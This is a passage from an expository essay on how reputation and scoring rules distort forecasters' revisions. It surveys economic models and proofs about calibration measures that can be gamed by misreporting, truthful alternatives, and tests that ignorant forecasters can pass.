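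One possible explanation is that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, as Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets (*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, 2021). If the volunteers did the same, some of their revisions were too large and others too small. A penalty on every revision would help with the ones that were too large but worsen the ones that were too small.

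### Reputation as a penalty

Many forecasters face an implicit penalty for revising, because clients think less of people who change their minds. In Falk and Zimmermann's experiment, described at the start, estimators made their two guesses agree once a principal could see the gap between them. The same paper includes a model of why this happens. In the model, able people know the right answer and always repeat it. Less able people get two imperfect signals and may have to choose between repeating their first answer and following the better evidence.

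In the model, suppose a less able person gets two conflicting signals, and let l be the probability that his first answer was right, given both. Repeating that answer instead of changing it lowers his chance of being right from 1 − l to l, a loss of 1 − 2l. If he changes his answer, everyone can tell that he isn't able. If he repeats it and everybody else does too, observers believe he is able with probability α, the share of able people. He therefore repeats himself if α times the value he places on reputation is at least 1 − 2l.

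Suppose the forecaster's first signal is right 60% of the time and his second 70%. When they conflict, his first answer has a 39% chance of being right, so repeating it lowers his chance of being right by about 22 percentage points. If half of all people are able, he will still repeat it as long as being thought able is worth at least 0.43 to him, where being right is worth 1. Since everyone then repeats their first answer, observers learn nothing from repetition. This fits the finding that consistency and accuracy had no detectable link among the estimators who could be hired.

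Falk and Zimmermann also ran an experiment in which participants could not get a job by being consistent. They asked 54 people to estimate the number of peas in a bowl, which held 3,000, and paid them for accuracy. Everyone received a sheet that gave an earlier group's average estimate, 2,615, and explained that such averages are often close to the truth. Half of the participants had already written down an estimate, which the experimenter had recorded, and could now revise it. The others had looked at the bowl but had not yet committed to a number. Those who had committed ended up further from the earlier group's average and earned less. Falk and Zimmermann attribute this to a wish to look consistent. The participants may also have grown attached to their own numbers, which would produce the same result even if they didn't care what the experimenter thought.

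Both experiments use tasks in which a skilled person has no reason to change their answer. Forecasters do have a reason, because even the best of them learn more as the election approaches.

Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, consider a manager who adjusts an investment as he learns about its prospects and wants to seem a fast learner. At first he exaggerates his information, and later he becomes too reluctant to act on new information. The survey *Learning from Experts* (2008) explains why the incentive reverses. Better information moves a person further from the common starting point. For example, someone starting at 50% should move to 90% on evidence that is right 90% of the time, but only to 70% on evidence that is right 70% of the time. Someone with the weaker evidence can look better informed by saying 90%. Later, observers compare his new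 position with his own earlier one, and a large change suggests that his earlier information was poor.

So reputation can make a forecaster too bold in his first forecasts and too steady in his later ones. A squared revision penalty causes only the second problem. A principal who looked only at how much the forecaster revised might not notice that his first forecasts were too bold.

### When changing one's mind looks good

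In Prendergast and Stole's model, admitting an earlier mistake always damages a forecaster's reputation. Li (2007), in *Changing One's Mind when the Facts Change*, shows that it can also improve the forecaster's reputation. In her model, a consultant receives two signals about whether a project is good and reports after each. The project's true quality then becomes known, and the consultant's future pay depends on how able he seems. Able consultants have more accurate signals than mediocre ones, and every consultant's second signal is more accurate than his first.

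If all consultants report honestly, the best record is being right twice, followed by changing from wrong to right, changing from right to wrong, and being wrong twice. A consultant whose signals conflict can therefore gamble by repeating his first report, which will give him either the best record or the worst. Changing his report would give him one of the two in between.

The gamble appeals more to the consultant who trusts his second signal less. If able consultants' information improves faster, they change their minds when the evidence changes, and mediocre ones sometimes don't. If mediocre consultants' information improves faster, both types may always repeat their first report, which makes the second report worthless. But if even the able consultants' first signals are poor enough, everyone is honest, because an early mistake is weak evidence about ability.

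A few able people can lead everyone else to misreport often. Li gives an example in which only one consultant in a thousand is able. An able consultant's first signal is right 95% of the time and his second is always right. A mediocre consultant's first signal is right 50% of the time and his second 90% of the time. When the two conflict, the mediocre consultant repeats his first signal about half the time. His final report is therefore right only about 70% of the time, compared with 90% if he reported honestly.

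Before the truth is known, a change of mind suggests that a consultant is able only if able consultants change their minds more often than mediocre ones. Suppose an able consultant's first signal is right 70% of the time and his second 90%. The two conflict in 34% of cases, and he changes his mind whenever they do. A mediocre consultant whose first signal is right only half the time gets conflicting signals in half of cases. If he reports every change honestly, he changes his mind more often than the able consultant, so a change is a bad sign. If he suppresses more than 32% of his changes, he reports fewer than the able consultant, so a change becomes a good sign.

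Li argues that a mediocre consultant may keep repeating himself, even though it makes him look worse in the meantime, because pay can rise steeply at the top. Where mistakes do great harm, as in wars or financial crises, clients may pay a great deal for someone who is almost certainly excellent and little for anyone else. The mediocre consultant then gambles on being right twice. In more routine work, where pay rises evenly with reputation, he gambles less and consistency remains the better sign of ability. A principal who rewards consistency without knowing which case she is in may favour the weaker forecasters.

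The principal could avoid the problem by asking for only one report, after both signals have arrived. The consultant then has no earlier report to defend and gives his best answer. But that answer reflects only his second signal, so she can't tell whether the first one agreed with it. Asking for both signals at the end doesn't help, because he can report the second one twice. Li concludes that a single late report is better when the principal only needs to know which outcome is more likely, and two reports over time are better when her decision requires a very precise estimate.

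Reputation can also affect when a forecaster first speaks. Smirnov and Starkov's *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk* (2026) models analysts who choose when to make a single prediction. In the model, any prediction hurts the analyst's reputation in the short run, and a later one hurts it more. An analyst's reputation gradually improves during silence.

### Adding a payment for accuracy

A principal might try to outweigh these reputational motives by paying for accuracy. In *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision*, Lukyanov (2026) works out when this succeeds. As in Li's model, each forecaster makes a yes-or-no forecast, sees a second signal and can then revise. Before revising, he may also learn whether a colleague made the same first forecast. After the outcome is known, he earns an amount equal to the probability that he is able, given his record.

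When a less able forecaster's second signal contradicts his first forecast, repeating the forecast gives him a better reputation if it was right, and revising it does if it was wrong. He repeats it if the gain from repeating a correct forecast, multiplied by the odds that the forecast was right, exceeds the gain from revising a wrong one. Repetition becomes less impressive as less able forecasters do it more, so in equilibrium they often repeat themselves only some of the time.

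In Lukyanov's main example, a less able forecaster's first signal is right 55% of the time and his second 62.5%. For an able forecaster, the figures are 82.5% and 95%. The results below assume that 40% of forecasters are able. When a less able forecaster's signals conflict, his first forecast has a 42% chance of being right. If he hears nothing about his colleague, he still repeats it between 22% and 25% of the time. If he learns that his colleague agreed with him, the chance that his first forecast was right rises to 59%, and he repeats it more than half the time.

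Lukyanov then adds a bonus for a correct final forecast. When the forecaster has no news of his colleague, his new forecast is more likely to be right than his old one, so the bonus makes him repeat himself less. After he hears that the colleague agreed, his old forecast is more likely to be right, so the bonus makes him repeat himself more. In the cases Lukyanov examines, with bonuses of up to 0.1 on a scale where being known to be able is worth 1, the rate of repetition stays above 17% without news of the colleague and below 58% after news of agreement. A bonus of a little over 0.4 would be needed to stop repetition entirely when there is no news.

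Even then, the result depends on what everyone expects. With bonuses of up to 0.1, there is another equilibrium in which all forecasters repeat their first forecast whatever they learn. Anyone who revised would damage his reputation by more than the bonus is worth.

A forecaster who repeats his answer after his colleague agrees is giving his best answer, but it doesn't reveal his second signal to the principal, who already knows what the colleague thought. This is partly because he can only answer yes or no. If he reported probabilities, his forecast would fall from 70% after he heard of the agreement to 59% after a contrary second signal, and the principal would see the drop. A strictly proper score would give him a reason to report it, although concern for his reputation might still discourage him.

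Lukyanov's own remedy is for the organiser to tell a forecaster about some of the times a colleague agrees with him, but never when the colleague disagrees. A forecaster who hears nothing then infers that the colleague may have disagreed, so he is more willing to revise. In the main example, this raises the share of correct decisions to about 79.2%, from 78.9% when the forecaster is told everything. Nobody appears to have tested the idea on real forecasters.

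### Do professional forecasters revise too little?

If professional forecasters hold back their revisions, each revision should help predict the next, as it did for the forecaster who went from 50% to 69%, 76% and 78%. The economist William Nordhaus tested for this in *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987) and found that successive revisions tended to go in the same direction. Coibion and Gorodnichenko compared revisions with later errors in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (2015) and found that when professional forecasters had raised their average forecast of inflation, inflation tended to exceed the new forecast.

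These economists could not simply have used the movement test, because the right amount of movement in an inflation forecast depends on how uncertain the forecaster is, and each forecast is usually reported as a single number. Augenblick and Rabin show that any sequence of such numbers could come from someone who updates correctly.

An average forecast can also move too little when every forecaster is honest and moves by the right amount. Suppose everyone expects 2% inflation, but it will be 4%. Each forecaster sees a private estimate of the true figure, with its own random error, and correctly gives it the same weight as his earlier forecast. The errors cancel across a large group, so the private estimates average 4% and the new forecasts average 3%, which is still one point too low. No forecaster could have predicted this shortfall from his own revision, because he can't tell how much of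 his private estimate is error. Coibion and Gorodnichenko attribute their results to limited information rather than strategy.

Studies of individual forecasters often find the opposite. The tournament volunteers changed their forecasts more than their growing certainty justified. Li cites Ehrbeck and Waldmann (1996), who studied professional forecasts of the discount rates on new US Treasury bills. Those forecasters also changed their predictions too much, and the ones who made the largest changes made the largest errors.

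However, that pattern doesn't show that they were honest, and small revisions wouldn't show that they were strategic. In Prendergast and Stole's model, concern for reputation itself causes exaggeration at first. Li points out that even when everyone is honest, changes of mind can accompany larger errors if most forecasters are mediocre and so are often wrong when they change their minds.

Honest forecasters may also revise too little because they give new evidence too little weight or interpret it as support for what they already think. To separate these causes from strategy, a researcher would have to change the reward for consistency while keeping the forecasters' information the same, as Falk and Zimmermann did with their estimators.

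## Calibration scores that an informed forecaster can improve by lying

Like paying for steadiness, paying for calibration can encourage lying, even though the principal must know the outcomes before she pays. Even honest forecasts rarely match the observed frequencies exactly. A forecaster who correctly gives a 50% chance of rain on each of ten days will see exactly five wet days only about a quarter of the time. If his pay depends on calibration, he has a reason to misreport later forecasts to offset bad luck in his record, and the more he knows about the coming days, the more easily he can do this.

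The usual measure is the **expected calibration error**, or ECE. The principal groups together all the days on which the forecaster gave the same probability *p*. For each group she takes the gap between *p* and the share of days on which it rained, and then she averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (nₚ/T) × |fₚ − p|

Here T is the number of forecasts, nₚ is the number of times he said *p*, and fₚ is the share of those days on which it rained. A lower score is better.

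Suppose the forecaster knows that the chance of rain is 50% on the first day and 100% on the second. If he is honest, he reports those probabilities. His second forecast is perfect, but his first is 50 points from the outcome whether or not it rains, so his ECE is 0.25. But if the first day is dry, he can lie and say 50% again on the second. It then rains on one of the two days he gave 50%, so his ECE is zero.

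| First day | Reports | ECE | Mean Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | 50%, 100% | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Dry | 50%, 100% | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Dry | 50%, 50% | 0 | 0.25 |

If he lies whenever the first day is dry, his expected ECE falls from 0.25 to 0.125. His expected Brier loss rises from 0.125 to 0.1875, so the principal could discourage the lie by penalizing him for both. If she adds *w* times the mean Brier loss to the ECE, this lie no longer lowers his expected penalty once *w* reaches 2.

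That weight is not quite enough to make him honest, because he can still do better by lying in other ways. With *w* = 2, he can say 58% on the first day and repeat it on the second if the first is dry. His expected total is 0.490, compared with 0.5 for honesty. In this two-day problem, honesty beats every alternative only when *w* is above about 2.22.

The Brier loss already includes a penalty for poor calibration, and it does not reward the lie. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) describe it as the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score. The calibration score averages the squared gaps between forecasts and frequencies. The refinement score is low when the forecaster separates the events that happen from those that don't. After a dry first day, an honest forecaster has a calibration score of 0.125 and a refinement score of zero. The liar has a calibration score of zero and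 a refinement score of 0.25, because he has put a wet day and a dry day in the same group. ECE rewards him for the better calibration but does not measure the worse refinement. Foster and Hart conclude that a principal who wants to identify experts should use the Brier score, especially as even a forecaster with no expertise can make his calibration score as small as he likes.

### Longer records and simultaneous forecasts

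The same lie works in long sequences. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence with three equal blocks. Suppose rain is a coin toss on each of the first 100 days, certain not to fall on the next 100, and certain to fall on the last 100. If it rains on 54 of the first 100 days, an honest forecaster finishes with an ECE of about 0.013. A strategic forecaster also says 50% on eight of the dry days. It then rains on 54 of the 108 days he gave 50%, so his ECE is zero. His mean Brier loss rises by about 0.007, half the reduction in his ECE, so stopping this particular lie would again require a weight of 2.

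A forecaster can also game ECE without seeing any outcomes first. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) consider forecasts made all at once, such as a doctor's estimates of the chance that each patient's tumour is malignant. Suppose 1,000 patients have true chances spread evenly between one third and two thirds. If the doctor reports the true chances, every forecast is different, so each patient forms a separate group. Each forecast is at least one third away from the outcome, and her ECE is about 0.48. If she reports 50% for everyone, her ECE is about 0.013. She would do almost as well by reporting 51% for everyone, even though those forecasts are miscalibrated and the true chances are calibrated.

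No fixed weight on accuracy prevents this. Take two independent events with chances of 50% and 51%. The honest forecasts have an expected ECE of 0.4999, and forecasting 50% for both lowers it to 0.25. The lie raises the mean Brier loss by only 0.00005, so the weight would have to be almost 5,000 to deter it. The closer the two chances are, the larger the weight must be.

The problem here is that ECE treats 50% and 51% as entirely unrelated forecasts. Statisticians often put nearby forecasts into shared bins instead, but then a tiny change can move a forecast across the edge of a bin. The **smooth calibration error** avoids such jumps. It is the largest value of

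(1/T) × |Σ f(r)(y − r)|

where *r* is each report, *y* is its outcome, and *f* is any function that stays between −1 and 1 and never changes by more than the forecast does. Nearby forecasts therefore get nearly equal weights. A forecaster who always says the same number and is ten points too high has a smooth error of about 0.1.

Smoothing doesn't make honesty optimal, though. Hartline and colleagues prove that, under ECE, the smooth error and the other calibration measures in use before theirs, replacing every forecast with the average of all the forecasts never makes the score worse, whatever the outcomes. A forecaster can therefore discard everything he knows about individual cases without hurting his score. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) shows that lying about a sequence can also improve the score in ordinary conditions. If the outcomes are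 independent and no probability is close to 0% or 100%, an honest forecaster's total smooth error grows in proportion to the square root of T. Some dishonest strategy limits it to a power of the logarithm of T, which grows far more slowly.

### What a calibration measure should do

Haghtalab and colleagues began the systematic study of this problem. They call a measure **truthful**, or incentive-compatible, if a forecaster minimises his expected error by reporting the probabilities he believes.

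It is easy to make a measure truthful, but the measure must also detect miscalibration. It is **complete** if the expected error of a calibrated forecaster shrinks to zero as his record grows, and **sound** if the expected error of a miscalibrated forecaster does not. A measure that gives everyone zero is truthful and complete but not sound. The Brier loss is truthful but not complete, because someone who correctly says 50% about fair coins has a loss of 0.25 however many coins he forecasts.

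Hartline and colleagues explain why the three properties seem to conflict. Suppose it rains every second day. A forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated, and so is one who correctly says 0%, 100%, 0%, 100%. A third, halfway between them, says 25%, 75%, 25%, 75%. His forecasts are closer to the outcomes than a constant 50%, and his Brier loss is a quarter as large. But it never rains when he says 25% and always rains when he says 75%, so he is badly miscalibrated. A truthful score normally improves as forecasts move towards the outcomes, whereas a calibration measure has to get worse partway between the two calibrated forecasters.

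### Leaving part of the record out

Haghtalab and colleagues' own measure makes it harder for a forecaster to cancel an old error with a new lie. The principal tosses a coin for each forecast to decide whether it counts, then computes the total smooth error on the forecasts that do. The score is the average of this total over all possible selections.

In the two-day example, this selection completely removes the benefit of lying. The honest forecaster's total, rather than average, smooth error is 0.5 before selection. His first forecast counts half the time, so his expected score is 0.25. The liar's two errors cancel if both forecasts count, but if only one counts, his error is 0.5. That happens half the time, so his expected score is also 0.25.

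In the longer example, the forecaster had four more wet days than he expected. Without the random selection, the eight lies reduce his total error from 4 to 0. With the random selection, they reduce his score from about 2.6 to about 2.1, because each selection has its own surplus of wet or dry days, which he can't cancel because he can't foresee it.

Lying still helps a little. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that honesty is optimal up to a constant factor: an honest forecaster's expected error is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest anyone could achieve, and the multiple is the same for every sequence of events and every length of record. This is a large improvement on the earlier measures, under which a liar could score zero while the honest forecaster's total error kept growing. But a forecaster who could cut his penalty by a fifth still has a good reason to lie if his pay depends on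 the penalty.

### Forecasts that people act on

Calibrated forecasts are useful partly because people can safely act on them. Someone who decides each morning whether to take an umbrella will do at least as well with perfectly calibrated forecasts as with the long-run frequency of rain. With miscalibrated forecasts she can do worse, and the difference is called her regret. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, ask whether a calibration measure can be truthful and also guarantee that a low error means low regret for everyone who acts on the forecasts.

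They prove that a complete measure with this guarantee cannot be truthful, even up to a constant factor. In their construction, the chance of rain starts at 50%, rises slightly after each wet day and falls slightly after each dry day. All the chances stay extremely close to 50%, but each change is half the size of the one before, so later changes can never fully undo an earlier one. As a result, some threshold separates the wet days from the dry ones, with the chance of rain below it on every wet day and above it on every dry day. Someone who took an umbrella only on days above this threshold would have carried it on exactly the dry days.

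She could have picked that threshold only by very bad luck, but the measure has to cover every user, so the honest forecaster's error grows in proportion to the number of days. If he instead says 50% every day, all the users treat every day alike, and his error can grow much more slowly, for instance with the square root of the number of days.

A simpler lie can also improve a forecaster's score. Suppose half of all events have a 20% chance and half have an 80% chance. An existing measure called U-calibration scores a forecaster by the largest regret of any user, and under it he does better to report 40% and 60%. If he honestly reports 20% but 22% of those events happen, a user who acts on anything above 21% will regret having ignored them. Forecasts of 40% and 60% are so cautious that an ordinary run of luck never makes a user regret relying on them.

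The forecaster's caution can still reduce the profit of someone who relies on his forecasts. Suppose she can buy a ticket on each event for 0.30 that pays 1 if the event happens. With honest forecasts, she buys only the tickets on the 80% events and gains 0.25 per event on average, counting the events she skips. With the cautious forecasts, she buys every ticket and gains 0.20, a fifth less. She has no regret in the technical sense, because she would have gained the same amount by relying on the overall frequency of 50%.

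Randomly leaving out forecasts solves neither problem. Qiao and Zhao propose a measure that, for every possible threshold, compares the sum of the forecasts at or below it with the number of those events that happened. The error is the largest difference. This penalizes the cautious forecaster, since far fewer than 40% of the events to which he gave 40% will happen. They show that if the measure is applied to a random selection of the forecasts, honesty is optimal up to a constant factor when outcomes are independent. When each chance depends on earlier outcomes, they get nearly as good a guarantee if a little random noise affects every chance. The noise breaks the first construction, which requires setting the chances ever more precisely. Real weather is unlikely to be so precisely arranged against the forecaster, so the impossibility result is probably less of a worry in practice than the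 incentive to be cautious.

### An exactly truthful measure for simultaneous forecasts

Hartline and colleagues found the first measure that is exactly truthful, complete and sound, the averaged two-bin calibration error. It has these properties when the forecaster makes all his forecasts before seeing any outcomes and the outcomes are independent. For each cutoff between 0 and 1, the principal divides the forecasts into those below it and the rest. In each bin, she subtracts the number of events that happened from the sum of the forecasts and squares the result. She then adds the two squares and divides by T². The score is the average of these values over all cutoffs.

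The proof considers one bin. Let *p* be the true chance of each event in it. The difference between the total of the forecasts and the number of events is partly due to misreporting and partly due to luck. Since the outcomes are independent, the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances, which gives

expected (Σ(r − y))² = (Σ(r − p))² + Σ p(1 − p)

When the principal adds up the bins, the last term becomes the total of p(1 − p) over all the events, which doesn't depend on how the forecasts are binned. The forecaster can affect only the first term, which is never negative and is zero if he is honest. So he can't do better than by being honest, even though his reports determine which forecasts share a bin.

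The binned versions of ECE are not truthful because they divide by the number of forecasts in each bin. The contribution of luck then depends on how the forecasts are grouped, and the forecaster can reduce it by moving them all into one bin. Hartline and colleagues show that many other ways of grouping the forecasts also give a truthful measure if the principal leaves out that division. For example, she could sort the forecasts by size and put the same number in each bin.

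For the doctor with 1,000 patients, the expected two-bin error is about 0.00024 if she is honest and 0.00025 if she says 50% for everyone, so honesty is only slightly better. If she knows all 1,000 patients' chances, she can also report their average for every patient. The first term is then zero, because her overestimates and underestimates cancel, and she scores exactly as well as she would by being honest. Hartline and colleagues prove that honesty is the only optimal strategy when she has to choose a rule for turning each patient's symptoms into a forecast before she knows which patients she will see. Otherwise, a principal who wants to know which patients are at greater risk has to reward accuracy as well. The principal can do that safely here, because adding the Brier loss with any positive weight makes honesty the only optimal strategy, as it does with a coherence penalty.

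The assumption of independence is essential. Suppose exactly one of two candidates will win, and their chances are 60% and 40%. If the forecaster reports 50% for both, his forecasts always share a bin, and their total of 1 matches the one event that happens, so his error is zero. If he reports the true probabilities, some cutoffs separate the two forecasts, and his expected error is 0.024. An election forecaster who covers many related races could exploit the measure in the same way.

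He could also exploit it if he made his forecasts one at a time. In the two-day example, saying 50% again after a dry first day gives a two-bin error of zero, compared with 0.0625 for honest reporting. The proof no longer applies because he has chosen his second report to offset an error he has already seen.

### Why no measure works perfectly for sequences

In August 2026, Gokul and colleagues proved that no calibration measure is exactly truthful, complete and sound when the forecaster sees each outcome before making his next forecast. This is true even if the outcomes are independent and the forecaster knows all the probabilities in advance.

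The argument is simplest for measures that ignore the order of the days. Suppose rain is a coin toss on each of the first ten days and certain on each of the next ten. There is a one in 1,024 chance that the first ten days are all dry. If that happens, an honest forecaster has made ten forecasts of 50%, all followed by dry days, and ten correct forecasts of 100%. He looks miscalibrated, although he has made no mistake. If he instead keeps saying 50% for the last ten days, it rains on exactly half of the days to which he gave 50%, and he looks perfectly calibrated.

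With long enough blocks, a complete and sound measure must give the second record a lower error, because nothing in the record shows that the forecaster lied. If he lies only in this case, he never does worse than an honest forecaster and occasionally does better, so his expected error is lower.

This example might not work against a measure that accounts for order, so the general proof compares two kinds of random record. In the first, the forecaster always says 50% and each day is a coin toss, so he is calibrated. The second is the same except that the forecast is 100% on every wet day. He is miscalibrated here, because it never rains when he says 50%. If the records are long enough, a complete and sound measure gives the second kind a higher expected error.

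We can turn the first kind of record into the second one day at a time. The error ends up higher, so at least one of these changes must raise it. That change affects only what the record shows if it rains on one particular day. A forecaster who knows that it will rain on that day therefore has a lower expected error if he says 50% than if he says 100%, at least after some history of earlier days. Gokul and colleagues then construct a forecasting problem in which this history has some chance of occurring. The forecaster lies if it occurs and is honest otherwise.

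The history may be extremely rare, so the proof guarantees only a tiny gain. For a record of 100 days, it is about 3 × 10⁻³² of the difference between the expected errors of the two kinds of record. The gain shrinks rapidly as the number of days, T, grows, though it can't shrink as fast as 0.99ᵀ, or even 0.999ᵀ.

Pahan Dewasurendra independently reached related results in two 2026 manuscripts, one of them titled *No perfectly truthful sequential calibration measure*. According to Gokul and colleagues, he requires honesty to be optimal even when the outcomes depend on each other, while their main result requires it only for independent outcomes. But his requirements for detecting miscalibration are weaker, and Gokul and colleagues also prove a similar result with weaker detection requirements. Suppose the chance of rain is 75% every day. Under any exactly truthful measure, someone who always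 says 75% must have at least a third of the expected error of someone who always says 50%. A measure that keeps penalising the second forecaster must therefore keep penalising the first, however long his record.

### Ignoring small errors

Adding a large accuracy term to the smooth calibration error, which doesn't jump as ECE does, makes the forecaster's lies smaller but doesn't eliminate them. Suppose he said 50% on the first of the two days, it stayed dry, and he now knows that it will rain. If he lowers his second report from 100% by a small amount *d*, his smooth error falls by about *d*/4, while his mean Brier loss rises by *d*²/2. Whatever finite weight the Brier loss has, the fall in smooth error outweighs the rise in Brier loss when *d* is small enough, so he does better by reporting less than 100%. If the Brier loss has ten times the weight of the smooth error, his best report is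 about 97%.

Gokul and colleagues instead remove most of the motive to lie. They subtract a threshold from the smooth calibration error and count anything below the threshold as zero. Luck gives an honest forecaster an error of roughly 1/√T, so they set the threshold somewhat higher, at T raised to the power −α, where α is less than ½. In a long record, his error then almost never exceeds the threshold, and he has nothing to gain by correcting it. They prove that, for long enough records, no lie can lower his expected penalty by more than

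¼ exp(−T^(1 − 2α)/32)

The threshold alone would leave the forecaster indifferent between honesty and any dishonest strategy that also kept his error below it, such as always reporting the overall frequency. The measure therefore also includes the Brier loss, whose weight can be small because it no longer has to outweigh a large incentive to lie. The threshold and the weight both shrink to zero as the record grows, so the combined measure is still complete and sound. An honest forecaster's expected penalty is at most a tiny fraction above the lowest possible, which is a much stronger guarantee than Haghtalab and colleagues' constant factor.

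The required length of the record depends on how much miscalibration the principal is willing to ignore. For kernel calibration error, a close relative of the smooth error, Gokul and colleagues bound how much a lie can lower the expected penalty, and she can calculate this bound for any particular record. With 10,000 forecasts and a threshold of 0.1, the bound is less than one part in a billion. With 1,000 forecasts and the same threshold, it is about 0.2, which is too large to be useful. She would have to raise the threshold to 0.2 to bring the bound below 0.0005, and a forecaster who always gave the same number could then be almost 20 percentage points off without a calibration penalty.

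The lightly weighted Brier loss also limits how far he can lie and still benefit. In the example with 10,000 forecasts, suppose its weight is 0.1. A strategy with an average squared misreport of *m* raises his expected weighted Brier loss by 0.1*m*, so it can help him only if 0.1*m* is less than the largest possible gain on calibration. Lying therefore can't help him if his misreports are typically larger than about 0.006 percentage points. That typical size is an average over everything that might happen, so he may still tell a large lie after an extremely rare run of bad luck.

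Unlike a penalty for incoherence, a calibration penalty can fall on an honest forecaster with coherent beliefs. This will almost never happen if the threshold is high enough and the record is long enough, but a principal with only a few hundred forecasts can't set a threshold that is both safe and useful. She would do better to base payment on the Brier loss alone, which already penalises poor calibration, and use the calibration measure only to find out what is wrong with the forecasts.

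## Tests that a forecaster can pass without knowing anything

A forecaster who knows nothing can also look well calibrated. Saying 50% every day works only if the event happens half the time, but other strategies work whatever happens. Economists have shown that he can pass almost any other test of day-by-day forecasts.

In this literature, a **test** is a rule that turns a record of forecasts and outcomes into a pass or a fail. The principal doesn't know what process produces the outcomes, so she wants a test that someone who reports the true probabilities will pass with high probability, say 95%, whatever the process is. She also wants the test to fail forecasters who know nothing. A test is **manipulable** if such a forecaster can pass it with high probability whatever the outcomes are.

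Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) give a simple example in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*. The principal checks only whether the average forecast of rain matches the share of wet days. The forecaster says 50% on the first day. After that he says 100% whenever his forecasts so far add up to less than the number of wet days, and 0% whenever they add up to more. This amounts to predicting with certainty that tomorrow's weather will be the same as today's. The sum of his forecasts is never more than half a day away from the number of wet days, so after 100 days his average forecast is within half a percentage point of the true frequency.

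### Passing a calibration test

He would fail a calibration test, because it checks each percentage separately and his 100% forecasts are sometimes wrong. No fixed rule for making forecasts can pass a calibration test for every possible sequence of weather. Suppose it rains whenever he says less than 50% and stays dry whenever he says 50% or more. Then every percentage he uses is at least 50 points away from the actual frequency of rain on the days he uses it.

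Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster can keep his calibration error small in the long run, whatever the weather does, by choosing his forecasts partly at random. Tomorrow's weather may depend on all his past forecasts, and even on the probabilities he will use to draw the next one, but not on the result of the draw. Hart reports in *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022) that many journals rejected the paper without review because the result "cannot be true", and that it was published seven years after the first version.

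Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give a simple method. Suppose the forecaster uses only multiples of 10% and, for each one, tracks the number of wet days minus the number expected. He has said 40% on 20 days, and 11 were wet, 3 more than the 8 expected. He has also said 50% on 20 days, and 9 were wet, 1 fewer than the 10 expected. He picks his next forecast at random, saying 40% with probability 1/4 and 50% with probability 3/4, so each probability is inversely proportional to the size of that forecast's error.

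If it rains, a forecast of 40% makes the surplus worse and a forecast of 50% reduces the shortfall. If it stays dry, the reverse happens. With these odds the two effects nearly cancel, so the sum of the squared errors rises by an average of 0.43 if it rains and 0.38 if it doesn't. If he were certain to say 40%, rain would raise it by 3.96.

He can always find either such a pair or a percentage with no error, which he can use again. Forecasts of 0% can never produce a shortfall and forecasts of 100% can never produce a surplus, so if every percentage has some error, there must be a surplus at one percentage and a shortfall at the next one up. The error that remains in the long run depends on the distance between neighbouring percentages. Foster and Hart show that, in a slightly different version of the method that uses average errors instead of totals, it is at most half that distance, or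 five points here.

Hart calculates that some strategy guarantees an ignorant forecaster an expected calibration error of at most ten percentage points after 1,000 forecasts, and at most one point after a million. An informed forecaster who rounds his probabilities may need roughly as many forecasts to reach the same error.

Foster and Hart call the method "backcasting" because the forecaster only repairs his past record, without predicting anything about tomorrow. They think it may help explain why good calibration is so common, for example in the published record of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight. They suggest that good calibration shouldn't surprise people because it is so easy to achieve, but they don't suggest that those forecasters hedge on purpose.

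### Why other tests have the same weakness

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that a principal can't find a better test than calibration if she requires the test to be fair to everyone who reports the true probabilities.

A one-day test shows why. Suppose a forecaster passes if the outcome he rated more likely happens, with a forecast of 50% counting as a prediction of dry weather. An informed forecaster has at least a 50% chance of passing, because the likelier outcome always has at least that chance of happening. An ignorant forecaster can guarantee himself the same 50%, whatever the weather, by tossing a coin to decide whether to forecast a 40% or a 60% chance of rain. If a longer test guarantees the informed forecaster a 95% chance of passing, the ignorant one can secure that too.

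The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and an imaginary opponent called nature. Nature chooses the whole sequence of outcomes, and a ten-day test has 1,024 possible sequences. The forecaster chooses a plan that lists what he will say each day after every possible history, which takes 1,023 forecasts for ten days. He wins if he passes the test; otherwise nature wins. Both may choose at random.

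Suppose first that the forecaster knows the odds with which nature chooses each sequence. He can then work out and report the true chance of rain after every history. Whatever the process, the test must give anyone who reports the true probabilities at least a 95% chance of passing, so he wins at least 95% of the time. He therefore has a good reply to any odds nature might use, but the reply depends on those odds.

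The next step uses the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. It covers games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, each has a finite number of options, and both may randomise. If a player can win at least 95% of the time whenever he knows the odds with which his opponent will choose each option, he also has a single random strategy that wins at least 95% of the time against every opponent. In the one-day test, that strategy was the coin toss.

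In the longer test, the theorem gives the forecaster a set of odds for choosing among plans. He draws one plan before the first day, follows it to the end, and passes with a probability of at least 95% whichever of the 1,024 sequences occurs. He needs to know the test but nothing about the weather. Because a forecast can be any number from 0% to 100%, there are really infinitely many plans, so Sandroni used a more general minimax theorem by Ky Fan. The forecaster's probability of passing may then fall short of 95%, but by as little as he likes.

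As Foster and Hart point out, minimax proofs like this one show that a strategy exists without constructing it. Finding it could be very hard, since a plan for 100 days contains more than 10³⁰ forecasts. The forecaster must also know which test he faces, or at least how likely the principal is to choose each test. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that no single strategy can pass all such tests.

An ignorant forecaster can still pass if the principal watches him for longer. In Olszewski and Sandroni's version of the theorem, the test has no last day, and she can fail him whenever she likes. The only restriction is that her decision to fail him on a given day can't depend on what he would forecast for later days. If he gives one forecast a day, this doesn't restrict her, because she hasn't seen the later forecasts. He can also pass if he forecasts a fixed number of days ahead.

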